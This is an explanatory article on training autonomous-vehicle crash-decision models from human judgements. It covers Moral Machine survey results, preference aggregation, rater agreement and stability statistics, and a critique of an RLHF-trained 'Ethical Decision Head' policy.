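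Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had forced people to choose between Black and white victims. The combined answers might have shown a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted racist cars.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine's creators argue that "treat equally" sounds attractive but could be described just as accurately as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They also point out that the new wording in the second study lowered support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

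Their own unpublished data came from 585,531 Moral Machine users who, after finishing their dilemmas, had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The most common position for gender, fitness and social status was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, although the same users' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of higher status. Preferences for the young and for law-abiding pedestrians remained strong.

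Each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, so users who made only small adjustments would have stayed close to their forced answers. Even so, both methods suggest that most people do not want a car to consider gender or status. The two methods give different results for age, since roughly 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat children and elderly people equally. A developer who collects crash scores should therefore give raters the option to treat people equally, and test several wordings of it before relying on the answers.

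### Approving of a car and buying it

Answers also depend on whether people are asked what is right or what they would buy. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked both questions in six online surveys of US residents. *Science* published the work in 2016. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number of lives saved.

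When participants rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car if they and a family member would be riding in it, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In a further survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car to buy.

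Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone benefits if other people's cars minimise casualties, but each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects its passengers. Regulation is the usual remedy, but participants disliked it here. They rated their likelihood of buying an autonomous vehicle at a median of 59 without a rule requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to minimise casualties, and 21 with one. The researchers warn that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays the adoption of safer vehicles. However, participants were imagining a product that nobody could yet buy, and the researchers note that opinions could change.

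The same person could therefore give a developer opposite labels for the same crash, depending on the instructions. Goodall wanted people to score how ethical an action was, which corresponds to the question about morality. If a manufacturer asked its customers which behaviour they preferred in their own car, the reward model would probably learn to protect the occupants.

### From 18 million answers to one model

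Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that can choose between crash outcomes. The system covers situations in which the vehicle has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. It works in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. An early version of the dataset contained 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people. The researchers described each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many characters of each type it involved and whether they were passengers.
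2. Fit a separate model to each person. The model gives every feature a weight, and an outcome's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights.
3. Average everyone's weights to get a single summary model. A vehicle has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so this happens in advance.
4. When a new dilemma arises, score each available outcome with the summary model and choose the highest.

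In the second step, the probability that a person prefers outcome X to outcome Z is

P(X preferred to Z) = Φ(β · (X − Z))

X and Z are the lists of features, β is the person's list of weights, and β · (X − Z) is the difference between the two scores. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns this difference into a probability, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley–Terry model.

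A simplified example with invented weights has only two respondents and two features. The vehicle can spare either two pedestrians or one passenger.

| Model | Weight per pedestrian spared | Weight per passenger spared | Score: two pedestrians | Score: one passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Respondent B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Summary (average) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

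The probability of sparing the pedestrians is Φ(0.2), or about 58%, under respondent A's model and Φ(−0.4), or about 34%, under respondent B's. The summary model's output is to spare the passenger because B's preference for the passenger is stronger than A's for the pedestrians.

Real elections can have different winners under different voting rules. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, in their summary model, the outcome with the highest score wins under simple plurality, the Borda count (which awards points by rank) and several other common rules.

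### What the accuracy figure measures

In tests with 3,000 dilemmas, the summary model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when a dilemma had two possible outcomes and 95.1% of the time when it had ten. The researchers estimated the result of the vote by sampling. Averaging the models evidently loses little information, but these figures do not measure agreement with real people's choices, and they could be just as high if the individual models represented their respondents badly.

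There is reason to think many did. Noothigattu and colleagues also tested the learning step on computer-generated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models led to the correct collective choice 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%. The Moral Machine's models had 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per person.

The researchers expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out in the average. Averaging should cancel random errors, but it won't remove errors that most respondents share. For example, if the forced choice pushed many people who believed in equality towards saving women, averaging the answers of a million such people would still show a preference for women.

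*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) partly solves the shortage of answers. It assumes that the weights of people in a group come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. The paper reports that this improved predictions of Moral Machine choices.

Asking fewer people more questions also seems to work. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity decide where to send donated food, with a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees as voters. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models fitted to their answers predicted such choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Food donations are much simpler to judge than crashes, but a small, well-informed panel may still suit Goodall's unhurried scoring better than a million casual visitors.

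### How a 60% majority wins every time

Suppose that 100 raters judge crashes in which the vehicle must endanger either its passenger or a pedestrian, and the risks are otherwise equal. Sixty raters always protect the pedestrian and 40 always protect the passenger. If protecting the pedestrian has a weight of +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, the average weight is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2

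The average is positive, so the summary model protects the pedestrian in every such crash. It would do the same with a majority of 51 to 49, where the average would be only 0.02.

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons leads to the same result. It gives protecting the pedestrian a score about 0.41 higher, which correctly predicts that 60% of judgements will favour it. The disagreement disappears when developers train a policy to maximise this score, because the highest-scoring policy always protects the pedestrian.

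Most groups disagree only about some cases. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed what averaging does to them. In their simplified model there are two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. The researchers treat each group's weights as an arrow. If the arrows point the same way, the groups agree about everything, and if they point in opposite directions (180° apart), the groups agree about nothing. With a minority of 40%, the model gives these results:

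| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

A proportional system would let the minority win 40% of the disputes in every row. Averaging comes close to this when the groups mostly agree, but it gives the minority less influence as the groups disagree more, which is when the minority needs it most.

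People might also exaggerate their answers to influence the average. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always cancel out whatever the minority reports and get exactly the result it wants. Whenever the two groups' answers settle into a stable pattern, the majority gets its preferred result wherever the groups disagree. If the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, no stable pattern exists. Paid raters would have little reason to exaggerate, but people answering an open public survey would have a reason if they knew it would determine how cars behave.

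The alternatives have drawbacks too. Taking the median of each weight makes it harder for an individual to manipulate the result, but in this model the majority then wins every time, even if everyone is honest. Another method is to follow the preferences of one person picked at random for each decision. In the example with 100 raters, the vehicle would protect the pedestrian in about 600 of 1,000 crashes. This method is proportional and gives nobody a reason to lie, but few people would want a random draw to decide who is put at risk.

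*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compares proportional methods with a single model trained on the combined answers, in a small experiment with Moral Machine data. The results suggested that the single model was biased towards plurality and majority opinions.

Averaging is also a problem in a worldwide survey, because each country's influence depends on how many of its people happened to find the website. The countries that Awad and colleagues compared in the 2018 dataset had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. Developers could train separate models for different regions or choose a weight for each country. They could also use a published rule for scenes that deeply divide raters. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion and debate alongside any formula, because no method of combining scores can reconcile people who hold conflicting values.

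### Survey preferences and official rules

In 2017, the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules for crash decisions. Some of the rules agree with the Moral Machine's results, and others contradict them.

| Moral Machine preference | Strength | German position |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | Strong | Required by Rule 7 |
| More lives over fewer | Strong | Left open by Rule 9 |
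| Young over elderly | Strong | Prohibited by Rule 9 |
| Women over men, fit over less fit, higher status over lower | Weaker | Prohibited by Rule 9 |

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, including age. Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a vehicle sacrifices a child in a dilemma, but they do not say that policymakers should follow the public's preferences on age instead of the rule.

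Robinson and colleagues also conclude that current guidelines contradict the public's views. Their review includes no new survey and relies partly on the Moral Machine, so it has the same problems with forced choice. Bigman and Gray's participants overwhelmingly agreed with the German rule on gender, and most agreed with it on age. Some people's views on children probably do conflict with the rules, but there is little sign of a conflict over gender or status when people can choose equal treatment.

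Some guidelines are also too vague to train on. Under the German code, people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Robinson and colleagues ask whether a pedestrian on the pavement is already involved, or becomes involved only through the decision to swerve. Raters who answered differently would give opposite scores while believing they were following the same rule. A 2020 expert report for the European Commission recommends shared ethical principles and public deliberation. Robinson and colleagues say this requires understanding public opinion accurately.

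Researchers have also begun to use the Moral Machine's average as a standard for AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generates 10,000 dilemmas and measures how far each language model's preferences are from the human average on nine factors. A language model could match that average perfectly only if it favoured women, fit people and people of higher status, and those choices would violate Rule 9.

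To comply with such a rule, developers can delete the forbidden features from the model. This works reasonably well for the Moral Machine because its software varied the features at random, but in recorded crashes, features tend to occur together. If raters can see age and favour children, a network without age as an input could still learn to favour short people who move in a certain way.

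## Whether raters agree with each other and with themselves

The Moral Machine's visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice, so its 40 million answers cannot show whether a visitor would have chosen differently a week later. A developer who trains on human scores needs to know how often raters change their answers to the same scene (test-retest stability) and how often two raters give the same scene the same label (inter-rater agreement).

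High agreement between raters and high stability in each rater's scores would not establish that the labels are valid, meaning that they measure what the developer wants them to measure. Two raters who always prefer whichever path looks less violent on video would agree perfectly with each other, and with their own scores a month later, but their scores would measure how the video looks, not how ethical the action was. Low stability does count against validity, because a rater who approves of a swerve and later condemns the same swerve, having learned nothing new, was wrong at least once.

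### Why 90% agreement can mean very little

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count the scenes that two raters label the same way. This count can be misleading if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

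Suppose two raters label 100 invented crash scenes, choosing between braking in lane and swerving. Both choose braking in 85 scenes and swerving in five. They disagree in the other ten, with each rater choosing swerving in five of them. They agree on 90% of the scenes, but each rater also chooses braking 90% of the time. If they labeled scenes at random at that rate, both would choose braking in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scenes and swerving in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

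The table compares this set of scenes with two others that have the same observed agreement. The last column pools both raters' "swerve" labels and shows the share that the other rater matched.

| Scenes (all figures invented) | Both brake | Disagree | Both swerve | Observed agreement | Kappa | Agreement on swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly divided | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
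| Mostly braking | 85 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 50% |
| Almost all braking | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the raters never agree that a vehicle should swerve. A reward model could match either rater 95% of the time by always scoring braking above swerving, without learning when swerving is better.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Two specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of the 60, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. Their agreement on which dogs to reject was 22%. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the specialists passed and rejected similar numbers of dogs, still with 88% agreement, kappa rose to 0.77.

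Kappa can be low because raters disagree or because one label is rare, so comparing it between datasets is risky. *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends checking each category's contribution separately. For crash scenes, the simplest solution is to publish the full table of labels alongside kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It can handle any number of raters, missing labels and numerical scores:

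α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the "mostly braking" scenes, the observed disagreement is 0.10. Two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ with probability of about 0.181, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181, or 0.45. With scores out of 10, alpha can count large disagreements more heavily by squaring the difference, so scores of 8 and 9 count as a disagreement of 1, and scores of 3 and 9 count as 36.

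Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, treat conclusions as tentative between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. This convention suits factual questions, such as whether a driver braked, better than moral ones, because two careful raters may disagree about ethics without either making a mistake. A developer should still report alpha. The 88% match between SHRP 2's coders and experts does not account for agreement by chance, and Mbrice and colleagues' 2026 experiment on 200 crash scenarios has no agreement figures.

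### The same kidney decision up to 20 times

To measure how stable a person's answers are, researchers have to repeat a question without making the repetition obvious. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this with choices about kidney transplants. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

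Six cases appeared once in every session of Study One and twice in every session of Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and changed the order of their characteristics to make repeated cases harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but many did not finish. The results cover the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

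In one of the difficult cases in Study Two, participants chose between two patients. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and would be able to work twice as many hours, but had no elderly dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers to a case that match their most common answer to it. It can range from 50% to 100%.

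| Repeated case | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, three easy cases | 99.0–99.5% | 98.9–99.5% |
| Study One, harder case 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Study One, harder case 2 | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Study One, harder case 3 | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, three easy cases | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Study Two, harder case 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Study Two, harder case 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
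| Study Two, harder case 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The researchers count a case as controversial if less than 75% of answers favour the same patient. Four of the six harder cases met this definition. They report in the abstract that participants changed their answers to controversial cases around 10–18% of the time, although the averages for these four cases are between 10% and 14%. Only five of the 52 people in Study Two gave the same answer every time to all six cases, while some chose each patient about half the time in a controversial case.

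Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Excluding every answer that took less than nine seconds lowered average stability slightly, from 93.1% to 92.1%. In the controversial cases, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer. For the two patients described above, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice.

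Difficulty better explains why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to estimate how far apart the two patients were in that person's priorities. In Study Two's controversial cases, answers were more stable when the gap was wider (a correlation of 0.43). The number of differences between the patients mattered less, since the patients in one of the easy cases also differed in all five characteristics. These correlations don't prove that difficulty causes the changes, but they suggest that a slow answer is often a sign of a close decision, and that giving raters more time will not necessarily make such decisions stable.

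### A larger follow-up

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed 404 who had given valid answers in at least three of five sessions. On average, these participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient.

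The researchers also trained models to predict each person's choices and tested them on answers left out of training. They split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the similarity of the models fitted to their different sessions. A neural network using the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. Predictions for the less stable group also tended to get worse as more questions passed after training.

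Changing answers may not be the only cause of the extra errors. People whose answers were less stable also considered more characteristics, which makes anyone's choices harder to predict from a limited number of answers. Developers still have reason to measure stability before they blame a model for poor predictions.

### What carries over to crashes

None of this is evidence about driving, because participants compared written facts about patients, with no moving vehicles, film or uncertainty about whether a manoeuvre would work. They were also ordinary members of the public with nothing at stake. Boerstler and colleagues warn that other moral choices, including those about autonomous vehicles, might give very different results.

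Developers therefore should not apply the kidney studies' percentages to crash scenes, but they can use the same method. The studies used pairwise comparisons and Bradley–Terry models, as a developer fitting a reward model would. The finding that close decisions are less stable is also likely to hold for crashes. This matters particularly for Goodall's network, which would handle the close cases that his written rules leave open.

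A choice between swerving and staying in lane also resembles sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley and footbridge cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six such dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Between 8% and 20% of them moved from one side of the scale to the other, depending on the dilemma, and the average was 14%. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.66.

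More than half of the participants changed sides on at least one dilemma, so the instability was not confined to a few careless people whom a developer could identify and exclude. Those who changed sides moved by 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale, so the changes were often more than small shifts around the midpoint.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that participants changed their minds because of further thought, which can be a good reason to do so. They brought 241 of the participants back for a third round, reasoning that a considered change should last. Instead, people who had changed sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of changing again. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

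### What one answer per scene does to a model

Suppose a rater gives their usual answer to a difficult scene 86% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two sittings agree if the rater gives the usual answer both times or the unusual answer both times:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.7396 + 0.0196 ≈ 0.76

About a quarter of these scenes would therefore get a different label on another day. The 76% figure assumes that every rater is equally stable. If stability varies across raters with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, similar to the spread in the kidney cases, the average agreement between two sittings rises to about 80%.

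If a developer collects only one answer per scene, about 14% of the labels for difficult scenes will contradict the rater's usual view, and the developer won't be able to tell from the data which ones. This may do little harm if the training set contains many similar scenes and the unusual answers are random, because the reward model can still learn the usual answer from the majority of labels, although it will estimate a smaller difference between the two scores. With only a few similar scenes, an unusual answer can easily determine what the model learns.

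The same problem affects the test scenes. A model that always predicted the rater's usual answer would match only 86% of the labels, because the remaining labels are the ones on which the rater departed from it. If a model is right about the usual answer in a fraction a of scenes, the accuracy that the developer measures is

0.86a + 0.14(1 − a)

A measured accuracy of 80% would mean that a is about 0.92, so the model would be noticeably better than it looked. But a developer can make this correction only after measuring how stable the raters are. Without that measurement, the developer could blame unstable labels for errors that come from a poor model.

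Including easy scenes can hide how unstable the ratings of difficult scenes are. Average stability in Study Two was 93% across the repeated cases because half of them were uncontroversial. A developer who reports a single average should also give the figure for difficult scenes. Removing the difficult scenes would raise the average but leave the model with little to learn from. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, answers to close cases provide the most information about where a person draws the line.

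### Error, bias and disagreement

If 60 of 100 raters prefer braking in a scene and 40 prefer swerving, the split could have several causes. The table compares three, assuming the developer asks each rater twice and then redraws the scene from a clearer angle.

| Cause of the 60–40 split (all figures invented) | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with themselves | Split after redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
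| Every rater wavers, choosing braking 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 60–40 |
| 60 raters firmly prefer braking and 40 firmly prefer swerving | 52% | 100% | 60–40 |
| A misleading picture makes 20 supporters of swerving choose braking | 52% | 100% | 40–60 |

Asking the same people again can show whether they waver or firmly disagree with each other, but agreement between raters cannot, because it is the same in every row. In the kidney case with the 53–47 split, two different people would agree about half the time, while the same person's answers were much more consistent. Most of that split must therefore have come from lasting differences between people.

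Random wavering is the easiest problem to reduce. If a rater gives the usual answer 86% of the time, a single label differs from it 14% of the time, the majority of three labels about 5% of the time, and the majority of five about 2%. The labels must be independent, because a rater who remembers a scene and repeats the earlier answer to seem consistent adds no new information.

Collecting more labels or averaging them doesn't remove a bias that raters share. In the bottom row of the table, even 10,000 raters would split 60–40, because they would all be judging the same misleading picture, like Frank and colleagues' ambiguous red light.

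The way researchers ask a question can have a similar effect. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in which the action people judged more moral could change with how they were asked. Goodall's raters could therefore rank two manoeuvres one way when scoring each and the other way when choosing between them. To measure such effects, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend testing different framings on the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. Studies that show each framing to a different group cannot accurately estimate the size of the effect on their own.

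Lasting moral disagreement among raters is not an error. If 40 raters in the minority consistently believe that a vehicle should not swerve into someone who was safe, collecting more labels will only confirm that they believe it. A developer who treats their answers as noise will train their view out of the model.

A rater's answers may also change because their moral views are changing, which is hard to classify as either error or disagreement. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer characteristics in later sessions. The choices alone don't show whether these people were tired and took a shortcut or had worked out what mattered to them. Developers should ignore the change if fatigue caused it, but follow the later answers if the participants' views had matured.

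### Remedies and their evidence

Repeating some scenes has the best support, because researchers discovered the instability that way. It also adds a manageable number of questions. In Study Two, the repeated cases took up 12 of the 60 questions in each session. For crash scenes, a developer could mirror the road from left to right and change the colours of the vehicles, so that raters would be less likely to recognise a scene they had already scored. The mirrored scene would also need lane markings and signs that are correct for the side of the road on which the country drives.

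Discarding unstable raters would make the dataset look cleaner, but it could leave mostly raters who apply one simple rule. Keswani and colleagues found that people who considered more characteristics tended to be less stable. It would be better to show raters their own conflicting answers and ask for their reasons. Both kidney papers suggest collecting reasons alongside choices, although neither tested whether this makes people more stable.

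Having several people rate each scene reduces random error in the average score and shows how much they disagree. But if each person answers only once, a developer can't tell whether the raters firmly disagree or are unsure of their own answers. Some scenes therefore need several raters who each answer more than once.

Written rubrics can help raters with facts, but they don't guarantee agreement. In the dog study, two specialists with similar expertise followed the same grading scheme, yet their kappa was 0.91 for right eyes and only 0.18 for left eyes. In moral scoring, a rubric can also create agreement by deciding the answer in advance. If it tells raters to give priority to whoever obeyed traffic law, high agreement will show that they followed the instruction, but it won't show whether the instruction was right.

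Recording how confident raters are would preserve information that a simple choice loses, such as the low confidence of observers in Kallioinen and colleagues' crash study. The link between difficulty and instability suggests that a label from an unsure rater should have less influence on training. But the large reversals in the sacrificial dilemmas suggest that a rater can also give clear but opposite answers from one week to the next, so scenes would still need to be repeated even if confidence were recorded. Boerstler and colleagues also recommend modelling indecision directly, which would require giving raters an option for when they find two actions equally good or cannot decide.

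Developers can also change the training method. Keswani and colleagues describe some methods that tolerate random errors in labels and others that give recent answers more weight. The choice depends on why people's answers changed, because favoring recent answers makes sense only if they are better thought out.

A developer can preserve disagreement between raters by training a separate model on each rater's answers. In the kidney follow-up, models trained on individuals had lower error rates than a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers. This is only weak evidence for separate models, because the two approaches also differed in model type and training data. A developer could instead train one model to predict how raters will divide, and use repeated answers to check whether they are firmly split. The vehicle can still take only one path in each crash, so someone has to decide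 beforehand what it should do when raters remain divided.

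## A policy trained on two hundred crash scenarios

A team at Stony Brook University has tried something close to Goodall's second phase on a small scale. In a preprint from August 2026, Mbrice and colleagues describe using reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a policy they call the Ethical Decision Head. The policy comes from a student project on automotive ethics that Wolf Schäfer, a historian of science, has led since 2020. According to Stony Brook University's *Programming Morality*, the project earlier used model cars on a racetrack, and the cars read bar codes to detect when they were approaching a person.

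The policy matched a casualty-minimising standard much less often when it learned from raters than when it didn't. The researchers think it learned the raters' moral preferences, but a fault in the training would explain their published results at least as well.

### Scenes made of numbers

The Ethical Decision Head would sit on top of ordinary driving software and take over only when braking could no longer prevent a collision. It can then only stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The network also has outputs for braking and accelerating, but the researchers blocked them.

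Each of the 200 scenarios is a list of 40 numbers, including the vehicle's speed and lane position, the number of passengers, the relative speed of the obstacle, and the number of pedestrians the vehicle would hit on each of the three paths. The researchers chose features that the CARLA driving simulator can supply so that they could connect it to the scenarios later, but the scenarios are not simulated drives. As in the Moral Machine, the outcome of each path is certain.

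The team wrote the scenarios according to a codebook, which also gives the correct action under two ethical theories. The utilitarian answer is the path that hits the fewest pedestrians. The "Kantian" answer, based on a much simplified version of Immanuel Kant's ethics, is always to stay on course, because swerving into somebody would use that person as a means of saving others. The utilitarian answer is to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The researchers used 160 scenarios for training and kept the other 40 for testing.

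The utilitarian task is very easy for a computer because the policy's inputs include the three pedestrian counts. A short program could solve it by picking the smallest count, with a rule for ties. If a policy does badly, either the training went wrong or the reward favoured something else.

### Codebook, coders and raters

Human judgement entered the project in three ways:

| Answers | Source | Question | Use |
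|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook labels | Written rules | What does the theory prescribe? | Measuring the policy's accuracy |
| Coders' labels | Two graders | Which action do the rules select? | Finding unclear rules |
| Preferences | Two raters | Which of two trajectories is more ethically appropriate? | Training the reward model |

When the two graders disagreed, the team revised the codebook and the scenarios, and repeated this until the answers were consistent enough. They kept no agreement statistics such as kappa or alpha, but these would only have measured how clear the rules were.

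Only the preferences are judgement labels. They came from two people in a college population who had never formally studied either theory, because the researchers wanted ordinary moral intuition. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings describe these two people and may not apply to anyone else. They are less careful in the abstract, where they conclude that human feedback teaches ethics "as humans live it".

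The researchers do not report how many comparisons the raters made, how often they agreed, or how often each rater preferred to stay on course. They also do not make clear whether both trajectories in a pair started from the same scene. If the scenes differed, a rater might prefer a trajectory that hits one pedestrian to one that hits four because the first scene was less dangerous, and that preference would be weak evidence of which action was better.

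### How proximal policy optimisation works

During training, each action earned a reward made up of two parts:

total reward = 0.3 × base reward + 0.7 × learned reward

The base reward represents fixed safety constraints. The learned reward comes from the reward model, which the researchers fitted to the raters' preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. A third part, off by default, can add explicit penalties for violating either theory, such as −100 for swerving into a pedestrian under the Kantian version.

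A scene with invented figures shows how the raters could outweigh the base reward. Staying on course would hit two pedestrians and has a base reward of −2, while swerving left would hit nobody and has a base reward of 0. If the reward model scores staying at 1.0 and swerving at −0.5, the totals are

- staying on course: 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.10
- swerving left: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35

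The policy would learn to stay on course and hit both pedestrians.

The researchers used the rewards to train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy begins with a probability for each action and tries actions in many scenes. A second network estimates how much reward to expect in each scene. Training makes an action more likely in similar scenes if it receives more reward than expected, and less likely if it receives less. The difference between the actual and expected reward is called the advantage.

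Large changes can ruin a policy that was working, so PPO makes them in small steps. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A is its advantage, the algorithm tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose the policy swerves left 30% of the time in some scene, and swerving left has an advantage of +1. Raising the probability to 36% makes both ρ and the whole expression equal to 1.2. Raising it to 45% makes ρ equal to 1.5, but the expression stays at 1.2, so going above 36% gains nothing in that round. If the advantage were −1, reducing the probability below 24% would gain nothing. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation of a stricter limit that needs more computation.

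Each scenario ended after one decision, although PPO can handle long sequences of them. Mbrice and colleagues kept the method partly because they eventually want to train a complete driving system with it. The policy made two million decisions in rounds of 2,048, an average of about 12,500 for each of the 160 training scenarios.

The reward model received much less training. The researchers updated it once every 50 PPO iterations, using 32 comparisons each time. If an iteration is one round of 2,048 decisions, this comes to about 19 updates and 600 comparisons, including any repeats but not counting a warm-up period. They originally updated it every 10 iterations but switched to every 50 to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples.

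In testing, the policy always took its most probable action, which can hide close decisions. If it gave staying on course a probability of 50% and swerving left 45% in every scene, it would never swerve left.

### The results and the researchers' explanation

| Training | Reported result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, with raters' preferences | 42.5% | Agreement with the codebook in test scenarios |
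| Utilitarian, without raters | 90.3% | Highest point on a training curve |
| Kantian | Reliably stayed on course | The same answer in all 200 scenarios |

A policy could get every Kantian answer right while ignoring the scene. The researchers therefore treat this condition as a check that the training software was stable, and do not claim that the policy learned Kantian ethics. The check is weak because the policy never had to tell one scene from another. The published formula also doesn't show what rewarded staying on course in the Kantian condition but not in the utilitarian one, with the explicit penalties off.

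Under the utilitarian condition, the policy that learned from raters never swerved left in the 200 scenarios. It either stayed on course or swerved right. The policy that learned without raters used all three actions in roughly the proportions the codebook called for.

Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded inaction or self-sacrifice, even when redirecting the harm would have reduced total casualties. They attribute this to omission bias and admiration for apparent heroism. On this view, the training worked, and the policy learned ethics as people practise it. The researchers ask whether human feedback is suitable at all for teaching a vehicle to follow one particular ethical theory.

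Such a result would matter a lot for Goodall's plan because it would show that a moral bias had passed from raters through a reward model into a policy.

### Does the explanation fit the numbers?

The policy was tested on only 40 scenarios. Its accuracy of 42.5% means 17 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 58%. Always swerving left, whatever the scene, would score 50% over the full set of scenarios, and choosing at random would score about 33%. Both figures fall within the interval, so the test is too small to show that the policy did worse than always swerving left or better than chance.

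The 90.3% may come from a training round, since 1,849 correct decisions out of 2,048 is 90.3%, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40, 160 or 200 gives that figure. It would then describe the policy's best round on scenarios it had already practised thousands of times, while the 42.5% comes from new scenarios. The two training curves make a fairer comparison. The curve with raters levels off near 50%, still far below 90.3%, so adding the raters' preferences and the reward model probably did change what the policy learned.

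The evidence for self-sacrifice is weak. The researchers report that the policy favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half the scenarios. But swerving left was correct in exactly half of them, so a policy that never swerves left must be wrong at least that often. We therefore can't tell from this figure whether the vehicle was sacrificing its passengers.

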